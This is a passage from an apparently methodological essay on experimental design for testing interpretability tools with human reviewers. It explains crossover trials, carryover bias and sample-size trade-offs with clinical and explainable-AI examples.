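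Reviewers in a parallel-group design need not know that another version of the tool exists, but those in a crossover design use both versions and may guess which one the laboratory hopes will do better. Including sham explanations can keep reviewers from knowing whether an explanation is real, although they may find out by checking it against the model's behaviour. It is worth asking reviewers at the end which condition they expected to do better in and whether they thought the explanations were genuine.

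### Crowd workers or practitioners

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted ordinary people as participants because they use predictive models and live with the results, and chose apartment prices as the subject because many people know something about them. For some tasks, expertise may hardly matter. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who knew about image classifiers did no better than people who did not, and the researchers suggest that future studies could use larger groups of lay participants. The experiment had 23 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is plausible because comparing pictures takes no technical knowledge.

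Even professionals misread charts of a model's calculations. Before their survey, Kaur and colleagues watched 11 people who worked in machine learning at a large technology company use the same two tools. The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed anything odd about the ages. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

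In the survey, too, at most 6% of participants could accurately say what the score meant on any given type of chart, although all of them had access to a tutorial. None of these data scientists worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts made them better or worse at finding problems. The findings do show that a job title doesn't guarantee that someone can read a tool's output. Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and were less willing to release the model.

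A study with crowd workers could underestimate the benefit of a tool that takes skill to read. It could also overestimate the benefit if practitioners would find most of the flaws without help. The laboratory should recruit the kind of people who will use the tool, and record their experience before assigning them to conditions. If it can recruit only students, the study will estimate the tool's effect for students.

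### Teaching people to use the tool

How well participants understand a tool depends partly on how the researchers teach it. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a tool around the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact supports one hypothesis against its opposite:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

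If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

Ten machine-learning practitioners completed a tutorial that took about 40 minutes and included questions along the way. They then used the tool to explain how a model had sorted news articles into categories. Seven struggled with the part on prior probabilities, which are the chances of each category before the model has seen the article. Some confused a negative weight with a negative value in the data, which led two of them to give wrong answers in the main task.

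Participants who spent longer on the tutorial, including some with less experience, tended to give more accurate and thoughtful answers. They may have learned more from the tutorial, or they may have been more careful people who took their time on both the tutorial and the answers. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to longer or shorter tutorials.

A comprehension check catches people who have missed the basics, but it can also bias the comparison between groups. Kölmel and colleagues assigned students to groups, gave them the tutorial, and then excluded six who failed a test of three or four questions, depending on the group. If one group faces a harder test, it loses more of its weaker members, and those who remain will look better for that reason alone. Six exclusions were probably too few to matter much in this study. It is safer to test general understanding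 before assigning anyone to a condition, and to let people who fail the questions about the tool reread the tutorial and try again.

People can know how to read a tool's output without knowing how to search with it. Researchers at Oregon State University built an interface that showed the reasoning of an AI playing a strategy game. According to the university's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2021), people who explored the interface in their own way had very uneven success. The team then tried adding a structured procedure, the after-action review, which the US Army developed for debriefing soldiers.

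*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment. The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken an AI course. They watched the AI lose a simplified version of StarCraft II and searched for faults in a diagram of the moves it had considered and the results it had predicted. The diagram contained ten known faults, such as a prediction that a damaged base would regain health, which the game's rules don't allow. The faults had arisen naturally, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice.

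A coin toss decided which participants would follow the procedure and which would search the diagram as they pleased. Both groups saw the same diagram. Those following the procedure had to write down what the AI had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found.

| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
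|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found (with part marks) | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified one of the ten faults | 18% | 12% |

The procedure almost tripled the share of faults found. Khanna and colleagues also describe its users as almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. A larger share of the users' reports was correct, so they did not succeed just by reporting indiscriminately.

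However, they also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain some of the gain. Keeping people searching for longer is useful in itself. An experiment with equal time would show whether the procedure also makes each minute more productive.

Everyone in the experiment had the explanations, so it measured the effect of the procedure, not the interface. The laboratory in the running example could easily confuse these effects. If it gave a careful checklist to the reviewers with the tool and left the others to improvise, it might credit the tool for flaws that reviewers found using the checklist. Both groups need equally good procedures, each written for the materials that group has.

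## The two-period crossover trial, step by step

After the laboratory chooses what reviewers get in place of the tool, it has to decide whether each reviewer works in one condition or both. Clinical researchers face the same choice when they compare drugs.

The simplest crossover trial has two treatments, A and B, and two periods. Researchers randomly assign half the patients to take A in the first period and B in the second, and the other half to take B and then A. These two orders, AB and BA, are called sequences. Each patient serves as their own control, because researchers can compare that patient's results on A and B.

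The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* describes a trial with 29 children who wet the bed. Seventeen of them took a drug for 14 days and then a placebo for 14 days, and the other 12 took the placebo first. The outcome was the number of dry nights in each 14-day period.

The number of dry nights might rise or fall over a month for reasons unrelated to the drug. A change that comes with time, whatever the treatment, is called a period effect. Giving every child the drug first would have been simpler, but then nobody could have told a period effect from an effect of the drug.

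### When medicine uses it

The FDA, the US drug regulator, advises that the disease should be chronic and stable. The drug's effect should develop fully within its period and then disappear completely, usually during a washout, a pause between the periods. Researchers should have evidence for all this before the trial starts.

Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, name asthma, rheumatoid arthritis and epilepsy as conditions typically studied in crossover trials. *A randomised crossover trial of daridorexant for the treatment of chronic insomnia* (2025) gives the usual reasoning: insomnia is a long-term condition, and the researchers expected the drug to relieve it temporarily, not cure it.

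The design doesn't suit a disease that steadily gets worse or a complaint that soon clears up by itself. It doesn't suit vaccines either, because vaccination can't be undone before the second period. Penn State's *Crossover Designs* explains that if A cures the patient in the first period, B's effect can't be measured in the second. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Dwan, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of fertility treatment, where a woman who becomes pregnant in the first period drops out of the second. Researchers in that field often use crossover trials anyway.

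In the running example, finding a flaw is like a cure because a reviewer can't discover the same flaw twice, so the laboratory prepared two sets of models. The same reviewers take part in both periods, though, so the design requires that those who give up the tool work as if they had never had it.

Some researchers have relied on a washout for people too. *Evaluation of a Scalable Information Analytics System for Enhanced Situational Awareness* (2016) describes a crossover in which emergency responders sorted simulated casualties, once with an electronic system and once with paper tags. Both simulations had the same patients in the same places, so the researchers separated the sessions by at least a week to let the responders forget the details. A week may be long enough to forget where a patient was lying, but reviewers could remember for much longer what a tool has taught them about flaws.

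### How the person and period terms cancel

Statisticians describe each result in a crossover trial as a sum. *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies* (2026), which deals with patients who switch between a drug and a close copy of it, uses a model of this form:

outcome = overall mean + person + period + treatment + carryover from the previous treatment + error

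The person term is how far a patient tends to score above or below the average, whatever the treatment. The period term is the same for everyone in a given period, and the treatment term is the same for everyone on a given treatment. Carryover can only appear in the second period, because nothing comes before the first. The error term covers everything else, including luck.

Suppose for the moment that there is no carryover. Leaving out the error, the model gives four combinations:

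| Sequence | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AB | mean + person + period 1 + A | mean + person + period 2 + B |
| BA | mean + person + period 1 + B | mean + person + period 2 + A |

We then subtract each patient's result on B from their result on A. The overall mean and the person term appear in both results, so they cancel, and it no longer matters that some patients are generally much healthier than others.

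The period terms don't cancel yet. Patients in sequence AB took A in the first period, so subtracting B from A also subtracts the second period from the first. For patients in sequence BA, it is the other way round. If the treatment effect is the A term minus the B term, and the period effect is the period 2 term minus the period 1 term, then

sequence AB: average of A − B = treatment effect − period effect

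sequence BA: average of A − B = treatment effect + period effect

Adding the two lines and dividing by two leaves only the treatment effect. Subtracting the first line from the second and dividing by two gives the period effect. Equal carryover from both treatments also cancels out of the treatment effect estimate, but unequal carryover biases it.

In the bed-wetting trial, children who took the drug first averaged 2.82 more dry nights on the drug than on the placebo, and those who took it second averaged 1.25 more. The treatment effect is therefore (2.82 + 1.25) ÷ 2 = 2.04 dry nights per fortnight. The period effect is (1.25 − 2.82) ÷ 2 = −0.79, which means slightly fewer dry nights in the second fortnight.

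Averaging the two sequence means, rather than all 29 children, keeps the period effect out of the estimate of the drug's effect. A simple average over all the children gives 2.17 dry nights, which includes part of the period effect because more of them took the drug first. With equal numbers in each sequence, both calculations give the same answer.

### Ten patients, worked through

Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, illustrate the analysis with ten patients, five in each sequence. The first patient scored 30 on A and 20 on B, a difference of 10. The averages were:

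| Sequence | First period | Second period | Average of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 30.6 (on A) | 21.0 (on B) | 9.6 |
| BA | 22.2 (on B) | 30.0 (on A) | 7.8 |

The two effects follow directly:

treatment effect = (9.6 + 7.8) ÷ 2 = 8.7

period effect = (7.8 − 9.6) ÷ 2 = −0.9

Patients scored 8.7 points higher on A than on B, and 0.9 points lower in the second period than in the first.

The standard error of the 8.7 estimates how much the result would typically vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial with new patients. Li and colleagues assume that there is no period effect and treat the ten differences as a single group. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.11, so the standard error is 2.11 ÷ √10 = 0.67.

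However, this calculation counts the gap between 9.6 and 7.8 as random variation, although the period effect may explain it. The adjusted calculation measures only how much patients vary within their own sequence. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, give the formula:

standard error = √( (s² ÷ 4) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

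Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two sequences, and s² is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the differences within a sequence. In this example the variance is 4.3 in sequence AB and 3.7 in sequence BA, which averages to 4.0:

standard error = √( (4.0 ÷ 4) × (1/5 + 1/5) ) = √0.4 = 0.63

The adjustment hardly matters here. The 95% confidence interval, the range of treatment effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 7.2 to 10.2 with or without it. The period effect is small enough to be due to chance.

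A larger period effect would make the adjustment essential. If the same patients had scored 6 points lower in the second period instead of 0.9, the estimated treatment effect would still be 8.7 and the adjusted standard error would still be 0.63, but the unadjusted standard error would be 2.09, more than three times as large. Dwan and colleagues note that, in general, a period effect in a trial with equally sized sequences doesn't bias the estimated treatment effect on average but does distort the estimate of random variation.

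### The same steps with 24 reviewers

Each part of the clinical trial has a counterpart in the running example:

| Clinical trial | Running example |
|---|---|
| Patient | Reviewer |
| Treatments A and B | Working with the tool and without it |
| Period | A block of four models, at 30 minutes each |
| Sequences | Tool first (12 reviewers) or tool second (12 reviewers) |
| Outcome | Share of the four planted flaws that the reviewer finds |
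| Person term | The reviewer's general skill at finding flaws |
| Period term | Practice or fatigue |
| Carryover | What having the tool first changes about later work without it |
| Error | Luck and everything else |

Suppose that the true find rates of 50% with the tool and 30% without it apply to the first block, and that practice adds 10 percentage points in the second block, with or without the tool. Suppose also that the two sets of models are equally hard and that nothing carries over. The expected results are then:

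| Sequence | First block | Second block | With tool − without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 50% (with tool) | 40% (without) | 10 points |
| Tool second | 30% (without) | 60% (with tool) | 30 points |

The average of the two sequences' estimates, 10 and 30, is the true tool effect of 20 points, and half the difference between them is the 10-point practice effect. If the laboratory had let all 24 reviewers start without the tool, it would have estimated the tool effect at 30 points.

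### How many participants it saves

A crossover trial needs fewer people than a parallel-group trial for the same precision because it compares each person with themselves. The size of the reduction depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between a person's two results. ρ is high if people who do well on one treatment also tend to do well on the other.

Suppose that results have a variance of σ² on either treatment. A parallel-group trial with N people has N/2 in each group, and the variance of each group's average is σ² ÷ (N/2), or 2σ²/N. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances:

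parallel groups: variance = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

In a crossover, the difference between one person's two results has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², which equals 2σ²(1 − ρ). With n people, the variance of the average difference is

crossover: variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The two designs are equally precise when these variances are equal, which gives

n/N = (1 − ρ)/2

With no correlation, a crossover needs half as many people as a parallel-group trial. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs a quarter, and with 0.8 a tenth. In the example from Li and colleagues, the correlation works out to about 0.38, so ten patients give about the same precision as 33 patients in parallel groups.

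Part of this saving comes from extra work, since, as *Crossover trials* points out, each participant provides two measurements in a crossover but only one in a parallel-group trial. With no correlation between a person's two measurements, the crossover needs half as many people but the same total number of measurements, which is why Higgins and colleagues see no statistical benefit in that case.

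The comparison is different again in the running example, because reviewers in the parallel-group version also work through both blocks, in the same condition each time. The average of two such blocks has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so the ratio becomes

n/N = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The table shows how many reviewers a parallel-group study would need to match 24 reviewers in a crossover:

| Correlation ρ | If each parallel-group reviewer does one block | If each does both blocks |
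|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.8 | 240 | 216 |

The laboratory shouldn't count on a correlation of 0.8. Each block has only four flaws to find, so luck has a large influence on a reviewer's score. Even if reviewers' true find rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between their scores in the two blocks would be only about 0.3. At that level, a crossover with 24 reviewers would be as precise as a study with about 45 reviewers who each do both blocks in one condition, which is still a substantial saving. More models per block would make the scores more reliable and raise the correlation.

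If the study used crowd workers, the laboratory could recruit more people, but it may not be able to find another 21 experienced auditors. Even if it can, it has to contact them, screen them and teach them about flaws before they examine any models. *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances* (Candel, 2018) compared the costs of crossover and parallel-group designs, including parallel groups with two measurements per person. Without carryover, the crossover was the cheapest way to reach a given precision when correlations were 0.15 or higher, provided that the two treatments cost the same or that recruiting a person cost more than treating and measuring them once. Studies with scarce experts will often meet the recruitment condition.

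Clinical crossover trials are often very small. Mills, Chan and colleagues (2009) reviewed 116 of them in *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* and found a median of 15 participants. Every dropout matters in a study of this size, because an expert who leaves after the first block has worked in only one condition and can't be compared across the two. An expert who leaves a parallel-group study halfway has still completed four models that count towards the comparison. The FDA guidance therefore recommends crossover trials mainly where researchers expect to lose few participants. Busy experts are more likely to finish if the laboratory books both blocks before the study begins.

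## Why learned knowledge carries over and biases the result

The calculation for 24 reviewers assumed that nothing carries over from the first block to the second. But a reviewer who has spent two hours with a tool that describes a model's internal activity has probably learned something, and will keep that knowledge after the tool is taken away. In a drug trial the assumption can be nearly true, because the body clears the drug.

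### What reviewers take into the second block

The most obvious knowledge participants carry over is the answer itself, so the laboratory prepared two sets of models. These sets must also contain different flaws.

Reviewers can learn what kind of flaw to expect even when the sets are separate. Suppose the tool leads a reviewer to a hidden trigger in the second model. The reviewer now knows that this laboratory plants hidden triggers, and will look for one in the sixth model with or without the tool.

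Reviewers can also learn a way of searching from the tool. If its descriptions keep mentioning the user's profession, a reviewer may start posing as a nurse, a lawyer and a student to compare the answers to the same question, a method that works just as well after the tool is removed.

Trust and distrust carry over too. A participant who has just seen the tool expose four flawed models in a row will be suspicious of the fifth, and may reject more models, both flawed and clean.

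In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) came close to measuring this sort of learning directly. They had 607 people play an investment game for money. Players saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to lend the borrower their stake. They made ten decisions alone and then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Some players also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone decided about the original ten borrowers again, without the AI.

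Players who had seen only the predictions showed no significant change in how they weighed the traits, but those who had also seen the explanations did, and the change lasted after the AI was removed. No players learned how their investments had turned out, so better feedback can't explain the difference. Bauer and colleagues also found that people learned selectively, which allowed misconceptions to persist. The experiment was not a crossover, and these results concern how people used information rather than how often they were right. Still, they suggest that AI help has little lasting effect unless it includes reasons, which most interpretability tools are meant to provide.

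### How large the bias is

Practice does not bias the estimate if it helps both sequences equally. People can change considerably over a session even when nothing else does. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review an AI's output in three rounds and estimate its accuracy after each. The true accuracy was always 80%. When the AI was finding faces in photographs, 107 people's estimates fell between the first round and the third. When it was sorting textbook passages by subject, 144 people's estimates rose with every round. Another 94 people's estimates also rose from the first round to the third, even though the researchers had varied the order of the passages.

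The shifts didn't differ detectably between the experimental groups, so they look like period effects. A crossover would cancel them, even though few researchers could have predicted their direction.

Carryover is harder to cancel because the two sequences bring different experiences into the second block. Some reviewers have used the tool, and the others have worked unaided. We can define one carryover for each:

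tool carryover = what having used the tool first adds to the later find rate without it

unaided carryover = what having worked unaided first adds to the later find rate with it

As before, we subtract each reviewer's result without the tool from their result with it. The carryover always lands in the second block, so it lowers the difference in one sequence and raises it in the other:

tool first: average difference = tool effect − period effect − tool carryover

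tool second: average difference = tool effect + period effect + unaided carryover

Adding the two lines and dividing by two removes the period effect but not the carryover:

crossover estimate = tool effect − (tool carryover − unaided carryover) ÷ 2

If the two carryovers are equal, the bracket is zero and the estimate is correct. Equal carryover simply looks like practice.

Suppose that the true tool effect is 20 points, the tool carryover is 12 points and the unaided carryover is 4. Leaving out any other practice effect, the expected results are:

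| Sequence | First block | Second block | With tool − without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 50% (with tool) | 42% (without) | 8 points |
| Tool second | 30% (without) | 54% (with tool) | 24 points |

The average of 8 and 24 is 16, which agrees with the formula: 20 − (12 − 4) ÷ 2 = 16. If practice added another 10 points to both second-block results, the differences would become −2 and 34, and the average would still be 16.

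Recruiting more reviewers wouldn't remove the bias, because a larger study would estimate the same wrong number more precisely. A tool that teaches people to find flaws by themselves is worth more than one that doesn't, yet the crossover lowers its estimated effect by half of what they learned. If reviewers kept the full 20-point gain after losing the tool, and unaided work taught them nothing, the estimate would be 10 points, half the true effect.

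Sparrow and colleagues checked the arithmetic with 4,000 simulated trials. With a true treatment effect of 2 and a carryover from the treatment of 1, the standard crossover analysis gave an average estimate of 1.5. They also reanalysed a real trial of balance training for 16 people with Parkinson's disease. Each person had three months of training and three months of usual care, in either order, with no washout. Training resembles an interpretability tool much more than a drug does, because people are supposed to keep what they learn.

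The seven people who trained first averaged 21.4 on a balance test at the start, 25.0 after training and 24.1 after three more months without it, so they kept most of their improvement. The nine who trained second averaged 20.6 at the start, 20.2 after usual care and 22.3 after training. The standard crossover estimate compares each group's score after training with its score after the period without training. The differences are 0.9 and 2.1 points, which average 1.5. In the first three months, however, the people in training gained 3.6 points while the others lost 0.4, a gap of 4.0. Neither figure is precise with 16 patients, but Sparrow and colleagues found significant carryover when they used a model that allowed for it, and they conclude that the standard estimate is too low.

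The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. Some reviewers may rely on the tool so heavily that they stop questioning models on their own, and then do worse without it than if they had never had it. Suppose this makes the tool carryover −6 points, and that reviewers who start unaided learn what to ask, which adds 4 points when they get the tool. The estimate is then 20 − (−6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 25 points. Because the laboratory doesn't know in advance whether the bias will raise or lower the estimate, it can't treat a crossover result as a lower limit.

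### Why a washout doesn't solve the problem

Researchers testing a drug can calculate how long a washout should last from the rate at which the drug leaves the body. No such rate is available for how quickly people lose what they have learned, whether about keeping their balance or finding hidden triggers. Sparrow and colleagues reviewed 36 crossover trials in Parkinson's disease. All 18 drug trials had a washout, lasting from one day to 12 weeks, but only two justified its length by how fast the drug leaves the body. Of the 18 trials of other treatments, such as exercise and brain stimulation, nine had no washout, and the other nine did not explain why theirs was long enough.

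The effects of learning last, like those of a vaccine, which Li and colleagues give as an example of a treatment that rules out a crossover design. A reviewer who has learned about hidden triggers will still know about them in the next condition.

A break between blocks is still useful because it lets tired reviewers recover. But if the break were long enough for them to forget general lessons about flaws, the laboratory would lose some reviewers, and the rest might learn about other flaws in their ordinary work.

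### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure. Researchers first test whether carryover differs between the sequences. If they find no sign of a difference, they analyse both periods as usual. If they do find one, they discard the second period and compare the groups in the first, as in a parallel-group study. This seems a safe fallback because nothing can have carried over into the first period.

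The test adds each participant's two results and compares the average totals of the two sequences. In the example, the totals are 50 + 42 = 92 for reviewers who had the tool first and 30 + 54 = 84 for those who had it second. The difference of 8 points equals the tool carryover minus the unaided carryover.

Unfortunately, a difference in skill can produce the same totals. Imagine that nothing carries over, but that by chance the reviewers who got the tool first are 4 points better at finding flaws. With a true tool effect of 16 points and a practice effect of 8, all four averages come out exactly as before:

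| | Unequal carryover | Unequal skill |
|---|---|---|
| True tool effect | 20 points | 16 points |
| Practice effect | 0 | 8 points |
| Tool carryover and unaided carryover | 12 and 4 points | 0 and 0 |
| Extra skill in the tool-first group | 0 | 4 points |
| Estimate from both blocks | 16 points (wrong) | 16 points (correct) |
| Estimate from the first block alone | 20 points (correct) | 20 points (wrong) |

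The laboratory can't determine from the four averages which account is true. Random assignment makes a large difference in skill unlikely, but with only 12 reviewers in each group, a 4-point difference could easily arise by chance.

This is also why the procedure misleads. When there is no carryover, the test gives a positive result only when the groups differ by chance. Researchers then replace the sound within-person comparison with a between-group comparison, which the same chance difference has distorted. Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure therefore finds nonexistent treatment effects more often than its stated error rate allows, and concluded that it was too misleading for practical use.

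The test also misses most real carryover. If reviewers' true find rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points and each block has four flaws, as in the last section, the difference between the two groups' totals has a standard error of about 18 points. That is more than twice the 8-point difference the test needs to detect. Even at the lenient 10% threshold researchers often use for this test, it would detect the carryover only about one time in eight, and it would give a false alarm one time in ten if there were none.

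Carryover that the test misses still biases the result. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* (Wang, Cong and colleagues, 2019) analyses a trial in which 48 people rated their vision from 0 to 100 with a new contact lens and a standard one. The estimated carryover was 9.5 points with a standard error of 12.9, which is far from statistically significant. The new lens's estimated advantage was 24.6 points when the analysis allowed for carryover and 19.9 points when it didn't. The 4.7-point difference is about half the estimated carryover, as the formula predicts.

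However, allowing for carryover raised the standard error of the lens effect from 4.2 to 7.7. A comparison of the first period alone also gave 24.6, with a standard error of 7.4, so including the second period did not make the estimate more precise. A laboratory that expects to have to allow for carryover might as well run a parallel-group study.

Li and colleagues report that the statistician Stephen Senn and others think researchers should use a crossover only if they have good reason beforehand to expect minimal carryover, and should then analyse the results as if there were none. Sparrow and colleagues would instead include a carryover term in the analysis, whether or not it is significant. In their main simulation, this removed the bias but tripled the variance of the estimate, even though each patient had an extra measurement before the first period.

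Senn's rule is the better guide to choosing a design because it requires the laboratory to justify the crossover before using its reviewers' time. Most interpretability tools would fail it, because a good explanation teaches its readers something. A tool that only flags suspicious answers, without giving reasons, is more likely to pass, judging by how little the bare predictions changed people's later decisions in the investment game.

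### The same problem in software engineering

Software engineers also test tools and methods on people, often with crossover designs. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, trace the debate over carryover to 2003, when Barbara Kitchenham and two colleagues argued against using crossovers in the field. One objection was that a washout would require participants to unlearn the tools and techniques they had just used.

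In 2015 Sira Vegas and two colleagues published guidelines in which they accepted the design but recommended that researchers deal with its weaknesses in the analysis. They recommended using a mixed model, rather than a simple test of the difference between two treatments, to account for practice and fatigue, differences between participants, carryover, and the possibility that one order is more favourable than another. None of the 38 earlier papers they reviewed had dealt with carryover in its analysis.

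To see what had changed, Frattini and colleagues searched the papers that had cited the guidelines by March 2024. They found 67 crossover experiments, with a median of 21 participants. Only two (3%) included carryover in the statistical model. Six tested for it separately, which the guidelines discourage, and 17 mentioned it as a limitation. Three used a washout, one of 30 minutes, one of a day and one of unstated length. All of these researchers knew of the guidelines, so the rest of the field probably does worse.

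The figure of 3% is less damning than it sounds, because in a study with two periods and no other measurements, a model can't separate unequal carryover from a difference between the groups, and the guidelines allow researchers to just acknowledge carryover in some such cases. It is more worrying that some authors assumed the crossover design had already dealt with these threats. Having equal numbers of participants start with each condition cancels period effects, but people can still learn more in one condition than in the other.

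### Whether trust carries over

Evidence on trust is mixed. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had 110 students check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules by searching 30 cooking videos with the help of an AI that recognised foods and actions. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples.

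Students who saw the AI's weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors over the whole task. Those who saw its strengths first seem to have relied on it too much, although they had a more accurate idea of what it did well. Explanations didn't remove the effect. These results suggest a tool that exposes flaws early could make reviewers more careful for the rest of a study. But students who saw the weaknesses first also did the hardest checks while they were fresh, which may explain some of the difference.

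Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found no such effect. In their experiment, 153 people checked an AI that drew boxes around faces. Depending on the version, its accuracy over three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. People noticed the changes, but their trust at the end did not differ detectably between the three versions. The researchers measured trust with a short questionnaire, which may miss changes in behavior. They also showed each person only one version of the system because of the risk of carryover.

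*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they had six seconds to accept the box or move it. The researchers measured agreement by how much the participant's final box overlapped with the AI's.

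In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs in a single session. The AI was right 60% of the time, but some people saw most of its errors early and others saw most of them late. The order mattered only when the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. In those cases, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the AI 19% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw most of them late. Early errors seem to have made people slightly more sceptical.

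In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that they were updating the model, and gave all three groups an identical second session. Average agreement in that session was 63%, 62% and 61%, and the AI's earlier accuracy had no significant effect on it. The earlier accuracy did slightly affect how accurately people placed the boxes, but only by a point or two when the AI was wrong. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

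This is encouraging for the laboratory, whose reviewers will see a different model every 30 minutes. The laboratory should remind them each time that the next model is new and may or may not have a flaw. The reminder may not work as well as it seems to have worked here, because reviewers in the running example decide for themselves how to search and when to stop, which makes them more like the students with the cooking videos than the people who have six seconds to move a box.

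More importantly, none of these three studies removed an explanation after people had learned from it. They varied when people saw an AI succeed or fail, so they provide evidence about trust but very little about what people learn from a tool about flaws and how to find them. Small order effects on trust don't justify assuming that the 12 and 4 points of carryover in the example would be small, or equal, in a real study.

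## Designs that avoid carryover or measure it

If a laboratory expects its tool to teach people something, it can choose a design in which nobody gives up the tool, or it can take the tool away from some people and measure how much of what they learned they retain. In the example from the last section, reviewers in the first block find 50% of flaws with the tool and 30% without it. In the second block, those who lose the tool find 42% and those who gain it find 54%. Suppose also that reviewers who work without the tool in both blocks find 34% in the second, and that those who keep it throughout find 60%.

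### Separate groups, with or without a pretest

In a parallel-group study, nobody switches:

half of the reviewers: tool → tool

the other half: unaided → unaided

Nothing can carry over from one condition to the other, but any difference in skill between the groups stays in the result. A pretest, an unaided block that everyone does first, can correct for part of that difference:

half of the reviewers: unaided pretest → tool

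the other half: unaided pretest → unaided

Both groups start the second block with the same experience, so comparing them in that block gives the right answer, 54% − 34% = 20 points. Strictly speaking, this is the tool's effect for people who have just practised without it.

The obvious way to use the pretest is to subtract it from each reviewer's later score. This can do more harm than good, because a lucky pretest score usually precedes a more ordinary one, and subtraction treats the whole drop as real. It is better to use the pretest as a covariate, an earlier measurement that helps to predict the outcome. The analysis predicts each reviewer's later score from the pretest and asks whether the reviewers with the tool beat their predictions by more than the others did. For N reviewers, with σ² and ρ as before, the variance of the estimated tool effect is

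ignoring the pretest: 4σ²/N

subtracting the pretest: 8σ²(1 − ρ)/N

using the pretest as a covariate: 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N

At a correlation of 0.3, which is realistic with four flaws per block, the covariate reduces the variance by 9%, while subtraction increases it by 40%.

The pretest takes half of each reviewer's time. If reviewers spent both blocks in their assigned condition instead, the variance would be 2σ²(1 + ρ)/N, so a pretest as long as the main block is worthwhile only if the correlation is above 0.5. To match the precision of a crossover with 24 reviewers and no carryover, the laboratory would need about 62 reviewers with the pretest but only 45 without it. A short pretest made of many quick items might do better, and using reviewers' records from earlier audits instead would take none of their time.

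### Everyone unaided first, then aided

Some researchers put everyone through the same order:

everyone: unaided → tool

No reviewer works unaided after using the tool, so the tool can't affect the unaided work. But the comparison also includes the effect of what reviewers learned in the unaided block, so in the example it gives 54% − 30% = 24 points instead of 20.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this order to test whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

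In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the other kind, they saw a case, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with them. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

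Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that mattered most, with weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows small edits that would reverse the prediction. The composite combines all four. Ten students took a second test with a different method and different data, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table combines both kinds of test:

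| | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME | +1.0 points | +11.3 points |
| Change with Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Change with prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Change with decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Change with composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

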